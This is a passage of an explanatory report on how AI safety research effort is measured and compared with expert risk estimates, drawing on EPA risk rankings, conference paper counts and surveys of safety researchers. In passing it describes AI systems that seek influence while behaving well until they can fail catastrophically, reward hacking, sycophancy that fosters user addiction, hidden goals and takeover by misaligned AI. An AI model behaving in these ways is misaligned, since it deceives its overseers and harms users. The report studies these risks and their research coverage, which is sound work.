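Morgenstern warns that this mismatch was not necessarily a mistake. The experts had estimated only the remaining risk, so a problem like industrial water pollution may have looked small because the EPA was already working hard on it. He says this explanation didn't apply to hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even though the agency had not been working on it for long. The experts had also ignored how easily the agency could reduce each risk. Morgenstern says this kept the project manageable and made it less threatening to the participants, since the results did not directly determine priorities.

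He still suspected that the EPA should shift money toward the neglected high risks. He expected diminishing returns, so he thought a large problem that had received little work would probably have some very cheap first steps, such as research or public education. He admitted that the EPA had not done the analysis to support this.

Law explains part of the mismatch. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the EPA got its authority from about a dozen laws with different standards, so it had little freedom to set priorities by risk. The public also judged risks differently from the experts. In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), the agency's head, Lee Thomas, said that people care whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly distributed, and that the experts had considered none of these. He expected comparisons of risk to become more important in budgets, but said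 they could not be the only factor.

### The 1990 review and its critics

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, complained in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* that Congress and the EPA had responded to each new public worry separately, without comparing it with the others. He had already asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 rankings, and 39 scientists, engineers and managers, mostly from outside the EPA, took on the task.

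The EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990) praised the attempt to compare risks but criticized how the EPA staff had done it. The staff had drawn up the 31 categories to match existing laws and programs, so they compared types of pollutant with sources of pollution, such as mining waste, and with groups of people, such as workers. They also left out habitat destruction and the loss of genetic diversity, which the board considered very serious. The board's health subcommittee questioned whether anyone could rank health risks accurately with the data available. The board added that even with perfect data, ranking risks would require value judgments, such as whether a risk to infants is worse than one to the elderly.

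The board's first recommendation was that the EPA direct its efforts to the best opportunities for reducing risk. This takes tractability into account in a way the 1987 rankings did not.

Members of Congress soon proposed applying the idea to research. One bill would have required the EPA to identify at least ten research topics related to the highest environmental risks and to budget for them. In *Not by Risk Alone*, Shifrin agrees that risk is a relevant criterion but objects to letting it dominate a research budget, partly because research is supposed to reduce uncertainty about risks. Suppose experts are sure that one risk has a probability of 1%, while another could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. A study of the second might show that it needs urgent action or none, so it could be worth more than a study of the first, even if experts' best guess for the second risk is lower.

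Shifrin points out that the board's own report highlighted the health risks with the firmest data, so in effect it ranked risks by the reliability of the evidence. If funders gave more money to research on well-documented risks, those risks would become even better documented, and poorly understood ones might never catch up.

Shifrin also argues that some programs need a minimum budget to achieve anything, and that comparisons of risk can hide who bears a risk and who is responsible for it. Another worry was constitutional, because the experts who compared the risks would work for the president's administration, and their rankings could make its budget requests look scientific and those of Congress look merely political.

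The legal scholar Donald Hornstein, whom Shifrin cites, questioned whether experts should overrule the public at all. He argued that scientists also make errors and have biases, including biases from industry, and that people have good reasons to fear risks that are catastrophic, unfairly distributed or beyond their control. If he is right, the gap between the EPA's priorities and its experts' rankings was partly a disagreement about what makes a risk bad, so better estimates would not have closed it.

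### What carries over to AI

Researchers could build something like the DALY for AI-enabled fraud by counting the money victims lose. They can't do this for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, so the benchmark for these risks has to come from expert judgment, as it did at the EPA. This makes a skew ratio much less reliable. To bring the ratio for AIDS down from 11 to 1, its burden would have to be about 15 times what the data suggest, since a larger burden also raises the total burden of all diseases. If experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 100, the choice of expert could easily turn a ratio of 11 into one well below 1.

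The EPA's experience gives some reassurance about circularity, because its experts worked for the agency whose priorities they were checking and still concluded that it was neglecting several of the largest risks. But Congress had set most of those priorities. AI safety researchers have more freedom to choose their own topics, so agreement between their estimates and their choices would be weaker evidence that the choices are right.

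The Science Advisory Board's objection to the EPA's categories also applies to AI. A list of AI risks copied from the field's existing research programs would leave out any harm that nobody studies, and a survey based on that list could not reveal the omission.

The medical studies also suggest a way to handle disagreements over method. Researchers can repeat the comparison with several reasonable measures of risk and see which mismatches remain. Depression looked underfunded in all three of the models for 2006, so its low funding needs an explanation. The result for perinatal conditions reflects the choice of model more than the NIH's funding decisions.

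## Counting how much research each AI risk receives

A risk's share of research can vary widely depending on whether papers, people or money are counted. In an invented example, two teams of 10 people each work on a different risk for a year. One team tests chatbots for biased answers, publishes 12 papers and spends $2 million. The other trains large models to study how they deceive people, publishes 3 papers and spends $8 million. Bias gets 80% of the papers, 50% of the people and 20% of the money.

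### Papers, people and money

Papers are the easiest to count because conferences publish their titles and abstracts. But counting papers gives minor results the same weight as major ones and misses unpublished work. Headcounts are closer to what the formulas for dividing researchers require. But many people work on several risks or spend only part of their time on safety, so someone has to estimate how they divide their time. Headcounts also leave out computing power. Spending figures include it, but one group may have a larger budget than another only because it pays higher salaries.

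*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided the credit for each paper by authorship, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper. On this measure, Carnegie Mellon University published 878 papers and OpenAI published 64. But OpenAI's papers had received 17,709 citations and Carnegie Mellon's 17,030.

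Citations measure influence rather than effort, and a few famous papers can dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues say their data appear to omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. Including them would raise OpenAI's total by more than 70%.

Companies also do research that they never publish as papers. Strauss and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that Google DeepMind has slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. In their data, its output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Output also fell at Microsoft and at three of the universities, so secrecy is probably not the whole explanation.

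Some company research appears in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. Strauss and colleagues left these out, and Silva counted only conference papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documentation of seven model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. They found that attention to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons grew over 2024 and 2025, the last two years of their sample. A count of papers can therefore miss much of the testing for dangerous capabilities. Searching the documents doesn't measure effort either, because a brief discussion of a risk was treated the same as months of testing.

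### Two counts of the leading AI conferences

Two studies counted safety papers at leading AI conferences. For 2025, Silva found that they made up 6.4% of all papers, and Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 12%.

Silva covered ten conferences from 2020 to 2025: four on machine learning, three on language processing and three on ethics. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Safety meant work on highly capable systems, such as making them easier to understand or preventing misuse and loss of control. This first pass kept doubtful cases. A second version of the model reread the safety and ethics papers and removed those that treated the topic as a side note, which cut the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

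The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025. Much of the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 1.5%. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers first outnumbered them in 2025.

To check the labels, Silva had a language model from another company relabel a sample of papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers at the first stage, which decided which papers to keep. They agreed on only 85% at the second stage, which decided whether the topic was more than a side note, and much of that agreement could have been chance because most papers passed. A human reviewer looked at the 34 second-stage disagreements and sided with the original model in 29. Without the second stage, the safety share would have been 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in each year.

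Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts from 2022 to 2025 for keywords. They covered three of the same machine-learning conferences and a family of language-processing conferences that includes Silva's three. The keywords included general terms, such as "harm," "risk" and "jailbreak," and terms for particular problems, such as hate speech, unfairness, violence, cyberattacks and misinformation. The share of matching papers rose from about 9% in 2022 to about 12% in 2025.

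Chalkidis and Søgaard had thousands of matches, too many to check by hand. They tried to avoid false matches by using specific phrases, such as "child abuse" instead of "child," and they say they care about general trends rather than precise numbers. But the trend also depends on the definition of the category. Their broad category grew by about a third in three years, while Silva's narrow one more than quadrupled in two years.

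### Why one count is twice the other

The choice of conferences explains little of the gap. The two studies share six large conferences, and leaving out Silva's three ethics conferences doesn't change the 6.4%. Silva also included AAAI, a general AI conference that Chalkidis and Søgaard didn't cover. Even if AAAI had published no safety papers in 2025, the share at the six shared conferences would be only 7.6%.

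The definition of safety affects the counts much more. Chalkidis and Søgaard count discrimination as a safety problem, while Silva classes most research on it as ethics. The table shows how adding the ethics papers changes Silva's figures for 2025.

| Papers counted | Share of all papers |
|---|---|
| Safety, at all ten conferences | 6.4% |
| Safety, without the ethics conferences | 6.4% |
| Safety and ethics, without the ethics conferences | 10.6% |
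| Safety and ethics, at all ten conferences | 12.4% |

Adding ethics papers at comparable conferences raises the share from 6.4% to 10.6%, which closes about three quarters of the gap. But the two studies don't count the same papers. Almost a quarter of Silva's ethics papers are about privacy and surveillance, which Chalkidis and Søgaard don't list as topics, though they do list factual accuracy, which Silva's definitions place under reliability. The totals are similar partly because these differences offset each other.

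The search method could explain the rest. A keyword search can't distinguish between different meanings of a word. Silva gives the example of "alignment," which can mean matching up two images or making an AI system follow human values. Strauss and colleagues first ran a keyword search, which kept about half of their 9,439 papers. They then used a language model to check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or 12% of the total. The keywords alone would have given a count about four times as large. This is an extreme case, because their keywords included common words such as "testing" and "evaluation."

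The number of papers counted as AI safety depends on how researchers define safety, even when a language model does the sorting, because the model applies the definition it is given. Silva and *Mind the Gap!* both used language models, but *Mind the Gap!* defined safety more broadly to include robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs. Of the 1,882 papers in both datasets that *Mind the Gap!* had classed as safety, Silva's first stage put only 27% in safety, with 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. The two studies agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so the definition of safety seems much less settled than that of ethics.

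A rough count can still support a reliable finding. If Chalkidis and Søgaard had missed nine in ten papers on cognitive and mental health in 2025, the true number would be 100 instead of 10, still only about 0.6% of the total. They found no papers on the loss of skills and only two on addiction.

But these figures cover AI conferences, and much of the relevant research appears elsewhere. Chalkidis and Søgaard review a four-week study that measured loneliness and emotional dependence in nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, and a study in a medical journal of whether doctors became worse at colonoscopies after working with AI. Psychologists and doctors may therefore be doing some of the work that AI researchers neglect.

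### What companies and universities study

Strauss and colleagues examined how much research deals with AI in everyday use. Research on safety and reliability made up 12% of the universities' generative AI papers and 16% of the companies'. The companies concentrated on testing models and training them to behave as intended, mostly before release, while research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

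They also searched all the generative AI papers, not just the safety papers, for terms related to eight topics. For each topic, the table gives the number of papers, adjusted for authorship, and the percentage that were also in the safety and reliability group.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Also classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
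| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score in training without doing what the system's developers wanted. Together the eight topics account for 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks of AI in use. They found no papers on addiction or relationships people form with chatbots, and only four on filtering and moderating content.

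The 4% and 6% are fractions of all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety, so they are not the research shares that a skew ratio needs. If the percentages in the last column apply to the adjusted counts, about 115 papers on these topics also belong to the safety group. That group has 693 papers after the adjustment, so the topics would make up about a sixth of safety research, or somewhat less if some papers cover more than one topic.

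The search terms also pick up papers on uses of AI, which don't add to research on its risks. Only 18% of the finance papers were classed as safety, so most were probably about using language models for financial tasks, such as forecasting prices.

### Sorting papers by risk

Two reviews tried to sort papers by the risk that they address. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, the reviewers searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 papers. They sorted these into eight types of risk, from the most common to the least:

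1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring
3. misspecified systems, whose designers misunderstood what the system needed to do
4. lack of control over a system's goals or behavior
5. unsafe exploration, when a system learns by trying dangerous actions
6. adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make a system fail
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behavior, which includes the papers on existential risk

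This ranking is useful as history, but it predates most research on chatbots. The search also favored topics such as noisy data, where "robust" is a standard word, because it required each paper to contain a form of "safe," "robust" or "align." The reviewers left out papers that applied only to one narrow use of AI, which may have removed work on harms in particular settings, such as medicine.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later assembled 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. The ethics papers were everything that two ethics conferences had published since 2018. For safety, they started with an earlier collection and added papers and preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including work that never reached a conference. The nearly equal totals result from these choices and don't show that the fields are the same size.

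One of them then gave each paper up to three detailed labels for the risks it addressed and separate labels for its methods, so that papers discussing a problem can be distinguished from those proposing a particular remedy. Among the 95% of papers that do not engage with the other field, 35% address discrimination, exclusion or toxic content as a risk, and 30% work on fairness or inclusive design as a remedy. The 35% figure is closer to what is needed to calculate a skew ratio.

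Even so, many of these categories are technical failures rather than harms that an expert could rate for probability and severity. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list a lack of interpretability as a risk and put much of the interpretability research under lack of monitoring. Such a failure could lead to a biased hiring decision or to the loss of control over an advanced system.

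### Explanations for the allocation

Strauss and colleagues give three main reasons why research on AI in everyday use is scarce:

- Companies have little incentive to publish findings that could hurt sales or help someone to sue them.
- Much research on alignment and testing grew out of concern about existential risk, which treats the model itself as the main source of danger, whatever people use it for.
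- Outside researchers can't see the records of how people use deployed systems, so they struggle to study the harms.

Commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities don't sell chatbots and still devote only 6% of their papers to the eight topics. A lack of data would better explain that low share. But incentives may explain some of the differences between topics. Universities published more than six times as many papers as companies on misinformation, but only slightly more on hallucinations and other errors. This fits Chalkidis and Søgaard's suggestion that companies favor work that makes people trust their products, since customers notice when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

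The influence of existential risk is harder to test. If it directly determined what people publish, papers on deceptive models or dangerous capabilities should be common, but Silva found very few. Strauss and colleagues could reply that the influence is indirect and explains why so many people work on alignment training. Counting papers can't show whether this is true, because alignment training also makes a product follow its users' instructions, so a company that only wanted to sell chatbots would do it too.

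Silva suggests that AI companies' safety policies determine which tests people build, and that these tests affect which research can get funded and published. The policies list the dangerous capabilities that should trigger new safeguards, and most cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. Silva's account could explain why safety papers so rarely mention race. It fits less well with the finding that only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities, unless most of that work appears in company reports.

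Asking researchers why they chose their topics would test these explanations more directly, but none of the three studies did this.

### Assigning methods to risks

Safety research is hard to count by risk mainly because much of it develops methods that could reduce several risks. Interpretability methods, for example, might reveal that a model is deceiving its developers, about to help a criminal, or treating job applicants differently by race. Anyone measuring each risk's share of research has to decide where to count a paper on these methods.

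Suppose a field has 100 papers, with 48 on interpretability, 28 on red-teaming and 24 on alignment training. These are close to the proportions Silva found among the three methods. The possible risks are loss of control, malicious use and discrimination.

One rule is to assign each paper to the single risk people most often associate with its method. Under this rule, papers on interpretability and alignment training count toward loss of control, and papers on red-teaming count toward malicious use.

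Another rule divides each paper equally among the risks it might help with. Interpretability and alignment training could help with all three risks, so each risk gets 16 papers' worth of interpretability and 8 of alignment training. Red-teaming can uncover both dangerous instructions and hateful answers, so malicious use and discrimination each get 14 papers' worth of red-teaming.

| Risk | One risk per paper | Equal division |
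|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 72% | 24% |
| Malicious use | 28% | 38% |
| Discrimination | 0% | 38% |

Equal division reduces the share for loss of control by two thirds, although the papers are the same. If the benchmark share for loss of control were 40%, its skew ratio would be 1.8 under the single-risk rule and 0.6 under equal division. It would therefore appear over-researched under the first rule and under-researched under the second.

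Allowing several labels per paper, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did, doesn't avoid the problem. If each of the 100 papers got a full label for every risk it might help with, there would be 272 labels. Loss of control would get 26% of them, close to the result of equal division. But a paper with three labels would count three times as much as a paper with one.

Both rules make doubtful assumptions. Assigning each paper to a single risk implies that interpretability does nothing about discrimination, while dividing it equally among risks implies that interpretability does as much about discrimination as about loss of control. It would be better to weight each paper by how much it reduces each risk, but that requires knowledge of tractability that is missing.

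Researchers could instead assign each paper to a risk by its stated purpose. But Silva found that 37% of safety papers do not describe any harm in their abstracts, so these would remain unassigned. Interpretability papers are especially hard to assign because only 2% mention a harm to people or social groups, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers. Leaving out the unassigned papers would reduce the measured share of research on whichever risks interpretability mainly addresses.

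The choice of counting rule affects some risks much more than others. Most of Silva's categories for ethics papers are harms or concerns, such as fairness and discrimination (1,778 papers) and misinformation (187). Most of the safety categories are methods, and just one paper has biological risk as its main category. But the dataset includes 422 papers on red-teaming and 124 on safeguards, and some of this work could stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. Depending on the rule, the count for biological risk could be 1 paper or more than 500. Counting only papers labeled with the name of a risk therefore tends to make catastrophic risks look more neglected than they are.

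The same problem affects the count of 10 papers on cognitive and mental health. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe evidence that people are more likely to become addicted to chatbots that flatter and agree with them, a tendency called *sycophancy*. A paper on making models less sycophantic might help reduce addiction without mentioning it. Strauss and colleagues found several papers on sycophancy and persuasion that they had first classified under alignment or other headings, so they counted those topics separately.

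Researchers can deal with some of this uncertainty by calculating the shares under several rules, as the medical studies did with several models of disease burden. They can also report general methods as a separate category instead of assigning every paper to a risk. In Silva's data, that would leave at most a little over a quarter of safety papers to divide among particular risks.

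## Surveys of safety researchers on which scenarios are likely

Judging research priorities against risk requires an estimate for each scenario, because an overall probability of AI catastrophe doesn't help anyone decide which kind to study. In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) asked specialists how they would divide the probability among particular scenarios. The average estimates were similar across scenarios, yet one scenario had received far more scrutiny than the others. The researchers pointed out this mismatch, so their survey is an early attempt to compare attention with expert estimates of risk.

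### Five scenarios and a catch-all

In August 2020 they invited 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance. Most worked at organizations such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, CSET and Open Philanthropy. Seventy-five replied, a response rate of 56%. The questions were about *existential catastrophes*, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused one and then estimate the probability of each of these scenarios:

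- *Superintelligence.* A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world, and very little of what people value survives. The name comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, although the book describes many other scenarios too.
- *Influence-seeking AI.* Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems behave well while this keeps them in use, but fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. Humans go extinct or permanently lose all influence over the future.
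- *Easy-to-measure goals.* AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, gives the example of a police robot that lowers the crime rate by making crimes harder to report.
- *War.* Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
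- *Misuse.* Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, other than in such a war. For example, terrorists could use it to invent a biological weapon, or a dictatorship could use it to crush dissent forever.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett chose these five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions. Like the EPA's list of environmental problems, theirs could have gaps, but respondents could account for omissions by putting probability on "other scenarios."

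### What the researchers answered

| | Each of the five scenarios | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate | 10% to 12.5% | 20% |
| Mean estimate | 15% to 18% | 25% |

Individual researchers disagreed much more than these averages suggest. The middle half of the answers spanned 15 percentage points for superintelligence (5% to 20%) and up to 31 points for the other options. Every option, including "other," had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Most respondents (64%) gave at least three scenarios a probability of 10% or less.

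The respondents' answers were, on average, between 9 and 18 points away from the mean. If the respondents had split into six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario, that figure would have been about 28 points. So the researchers were far from agreement, but they had not split into such camps.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (answers as certain as the odds on a fair die).

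Alexander, who saw the unpublished full results, noticed that people were somewhat more worried about scenarios related to their own work. Policy specialists gave higher probabilities to war and misuse, and technical researchers to failures in making AI systems pursue the right goals. He estimated from the graphs that the difference was around 10% versus 15%. Circularity would produce this pattern, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement between individuals. Inviting more policy specialists would still raise the benchmark shares of war and misuse.

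Since their first year in AI safety or governance, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario, which suggests that working in the field does not simply reinforce people's initial beliefs. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett caution that these researchers may have come to expect some other catastrophe first, rather than to find the superintelligence scenario less plausible in itself. Almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so, and any probability given to a new scenario has to come from the old ones.

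### Did superintelligence get too much attention?

Both the medians and the means imply a benchmark share of roughly 12% to 18% for superintelligence. If the scenario received 40% of the research on AI catastrophes, its skew ratio would be between about 2 and 3. But nobody measured its actual share of the research. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote that superintelligence had received far more scrutiny based on their knowledge of the field, without counting papers, people or money.

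By scrutiny they apparently meant analysis of how a scenario might happen and how likely it is. They recommended looking for new scenarios and examining the neglected ones in more detail, because many of these existed only in blog posts. They did not conclude that the field should move its technical researchers to other risks. The wide disagreement supports this more modest proposal, since a study that settled even part of the disagreement could change what the field works on. They admitted that earlier attempts had not resolved the disagreement, which might mean that progress is difficult, but they thought there had been few such attempts.

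Superintelligence had also received more scrutiny partly because the scenario was described earlier. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, while the descriptions the survey cited for the other four scenarios dated from 2016 to 2019, so people had had longer to write about superintelligence. A comparison of total past work would therefore show a skew even if researchers were dividing their new work evenly by 2020.

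The result depends heavily on how finely the risks are divided. Superintelligence, influence-seeking AI and easy-to-measure goals all involve AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave the three a combined probability of 50%. If they are treated as one category, its skew ratio cannot exceed 2, because the research share cannot exceed 100%. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett say that most of the community's discussion of existential risk from AI was about powerful systems of this kind taking control. That would put the ratio for discussion between 1 and 2, which is weak evidence of a mistake. Much of the technical work could also help with more than one of the three scenarios. For example, a way to detect hidden goals would be useful against one hostile system or many.

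The ratio also depends on which expert is chosen. With the same invented research share of 40%, it would be 8 for a researcher who gave superintelligence 5%, 2 for one who gave it 20%, and about 0.6 for one who gave it 70%. The last researcher would therefore want more work on superintelligence.

The scenarios also differ in severity, so their conditional probabilities cannot be used directly as benchmark shares. In the scenario about easy-to-measure goals, humans lose some of their influence over the future, while in the one about influence-seeking AI they lose all of it or die out. If all six options were equally likely but the loss in the easy-to-measure goals scenario were half as large as in each of the others, its benchmark share would fall from 17% to 9%.

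### An attempt to rank fields of research

A commenter on the survey tried to turn the answers into research priorities. He matched each scenario to the research field that would make it less likely and calculated how much each field mattered, leaving out tractability and neglectedness. By this calculation, work on cooperation was only half as important as work on the hardest problems in controlling AI. He found this surprising and asked whether it made sense.

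One of the survey's authors replied that the results could not support such a ranking. The respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and fields did not correspond to scenarios one to one. For instance, better cooperation would probably reduce both the risk of war and the risk that someone builds a badly controlled AI system. The author thought comparing specific plans would be more useful.

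The commenter answered that uncertainty was no reason to discard the estimates when nobody had better ones. He also doubted that misaligned AI overlapped much with war and misuse. Finally, he asked whether the main fields were at least within a factor of ten of one another in importance. The average answers suggest that the scenarios were similarly close in likelihood, and correcting for overlap probably wouldn't change that. But a field's importance also depends on how many scenarios it affects, and the survey has no data on this.

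### Problems with the questions

*Lessons learned running the Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, 2021) describes what went wrong with the survey. The team tested the questions on about 10 people, who thought aloud as they answered. One tester would suggest changing whether the scenarios could overlap, and the next would suggest changing it back. Several respondents later complained about the overlap.

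Clarke was more worried about vague concepts, because two people can read a question differently without anyone noticing. The survey counted a catastrophe as due to AI if different decisions about developing or using AI could have prevented it. On a strict reading, this includes catastrophes caused by too little AI, such as a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have averted. One author confirmed that they had intended to include such cases but could not say whether respondents had understood this. Respondents who considered these cases would have had a reason to put more probability on "other scenarios."

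The organizers also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. Clarke warns that strict tests of expertise can bias a survey, since people who have thought longest about a scenario probably take it more seriously. An hour is a low bar, but the rule could still have raised the estimates for obscure scenarios by excluding people who had never thought them worth an hour. This might partly explain why the famous scenario and the less famous ones received similar estimates.

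The team did not commit to an analysis before seeing the data, which Clarke considers a reason to be more skeptical of the conclusions. He suggests that interviews or a *Delphi study* might have worked better for such a small population. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own answers.

### The "other scenarios"

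"Other" received the highest median of the six options, but it is a catch-all and may cover a dozen scenarios that are each quite unlikely. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

The mean of 25% for "other" is a problem for a skew ratio, because about a quarter of the benchmark share belongs to unnamed scenarios, and nobody can search for papers about those. The ratio for "other" would be close to zero no matter what researchers worked on, since any relevant paper would be labeled as something else. Leaving the option out would treat the list as complete and raise the benchmark shares of the five named scenarios by about a third. The result supports exploratory research more than it supports any particular division of existing work.

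Later interviews suggest what the missing scenarios might be. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 how AI was most likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted to some degree the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. The others may not have taken a side, since McLean did not raise every topic with everyone.

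Nora Belrose estimated about a 1% chance of a takeover and about a 5% chance that AI would make extreme inequality permanent. Gillian Hadfield worried that AI systems that don't follow social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions, and that the economy might never recover. Daniel Filan imagined AI systems running an economy that no longer needed people, with humans confined to something like a wildlife reserve. Four of the 17 leaned strongly toward thinking that events would be too complicated for any simple story.

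McLean found more opposition to the traditional view than he had expected. But everyone he interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Concerns also vary among a wider range of experts. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick their top three concerns from 24 risks, at most 27% chose any one risk.

### Bensinger's survey

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been for each of two reasons:

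1. humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research
2. AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended

The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%. These are absolute probabilities, unlike the estimates for the five scenarios. The two reasons overlap, so the answers cannot be added together.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had also asked for an absolute probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and the median answer was 10%. Their question covered war and misuse as well as misaligned AI, so this median should have been higher than Bensinger's second one. It was instead a third as large, though the two surveys were done within nine months of each other and covered much the same community.

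The mix of respondents explains part of the gap. In Bensinger's survey, 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. Their mean answer to the second question was 80%. But the median was still 26% without the MIRI staff and the respondents who named no employer.

The format may also have mattered. The earlier survey offered a list of answers, with 14 below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but many of them knew that he considered the risk high. His phrase "drastically less than it could have been" may also sound more likely than "existential catastrophe." Nobody tested these explanations. Tripling the absolute probability of AI catastrophes would triple their expected harm in any comparison with fraud or discrimination.

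Bensinger also checked a public prediction he first made in 2017, that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% probability to a catastrophe caused by unsolved technical problems. On his first question, which was close to that claim, only 11 of 19 (58%) gave a probability that high. He thought opinion might have shifted since 2017, but the result also suggests that insiders can overestimate how much their colleagues agree with them.

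### How much research could help

Both surveys included a question that most estimates of risk leave out. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about a world in which AI safety and governance received no further work or money from people in effective altruism and related movements. According to Alexander, the median probability of catastrophe was about 25% in that world, compared with about 10% otherwise. A benchmark based on the 10% figure would therefore leave out the risk that respondents expected future work to prevent, which was more than half of the total.

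This is the kind of estimate needed for risks that research keeps low, but the respondents were judging the value of work that they and their colleagues do. They also gave one figure for all catastrophes together, which doesn't show whether the work would do more to prevent catastrophes from misaligned AI or from war.

For his first question, Bensinger told respondents to imagine a huge research effort, such as ten thousand top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone builds highly advanced AI. Their answers are rough estimates of how much risk that effort would remove. The answers depend on both the size of the risk and its tractability, but one more researcher could reduce the risk by much less than the average researcher in that effort would.

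One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, and explained that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Others pointed out that companies might not use a solution even if researchers found one. For people with these views, a very high risk is only a limited argument for more technical research.

### Questions asked since 2021

Respondents answered the scenario survey more than six years ago, over two years before the release of ChatGPT. Later surveys of this community have included more questions about what to do. In October and November 2022, the research group Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people with knowledge of AI governance for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* and received 107 responses. Respondents gave their overall plan for managing advanced AI, said how they would feel about funding each of 53 possible goals, and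 estimated the total risk of existential catastrophe.

In February 2026, the organizers of an invitation-only meeting on existential risk surveyed its attendees. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

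The organizers asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into each kind of risk, but not how this probability divides among scenarios. The scale ran from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more." The average was +0.78 for a takeover by humans who use AI, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. For a takeover by misaligned AI, the average was −0.14.

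The question was about the next unit of resources, so a good answer would take into account tractability and existing work as well as likelihood. A score of −0.14 therefore does not mean that the attendees thought misaligned AI was unlikely. One attendee reported focusing on whichever issues were most neglected. Opinions also varied with expected timing. People who expected AI able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned toward less. This fits the Future of Humanity Institute's argument that extra work on a risk is worth more if the risk arrives early.

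Attendees could also choose up to three types of work that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked 10th out of 14, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. So although the group considered the danger very large, it did not see technical research as the best use of additional resources.

A critic in the comments called the survey an echo chamber. He argued that the organizers had invited people who largely shared one outlook and had recommended essays by prominent members of the community that called for more attention to human takeovers. He guessed that the invited group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. One of the organizers agreed that the effect was real but thought it was smaller than the critic suggested, because attendees' votes had soon determined which essays were most prominent and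 many people had probably answered before reading them.

The critic also found the question ambiguous. Some attendees may have wanted every kind of work to grow, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed budget, so it is hard to say whether the −0.14 means that attendees wanted cuts. The ambiguity matters less for the order of the risks, because on either reading attendees gave human takeover higher priority for new resources than misaligned AI.

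## A panel of 272 experts rates 24 risks

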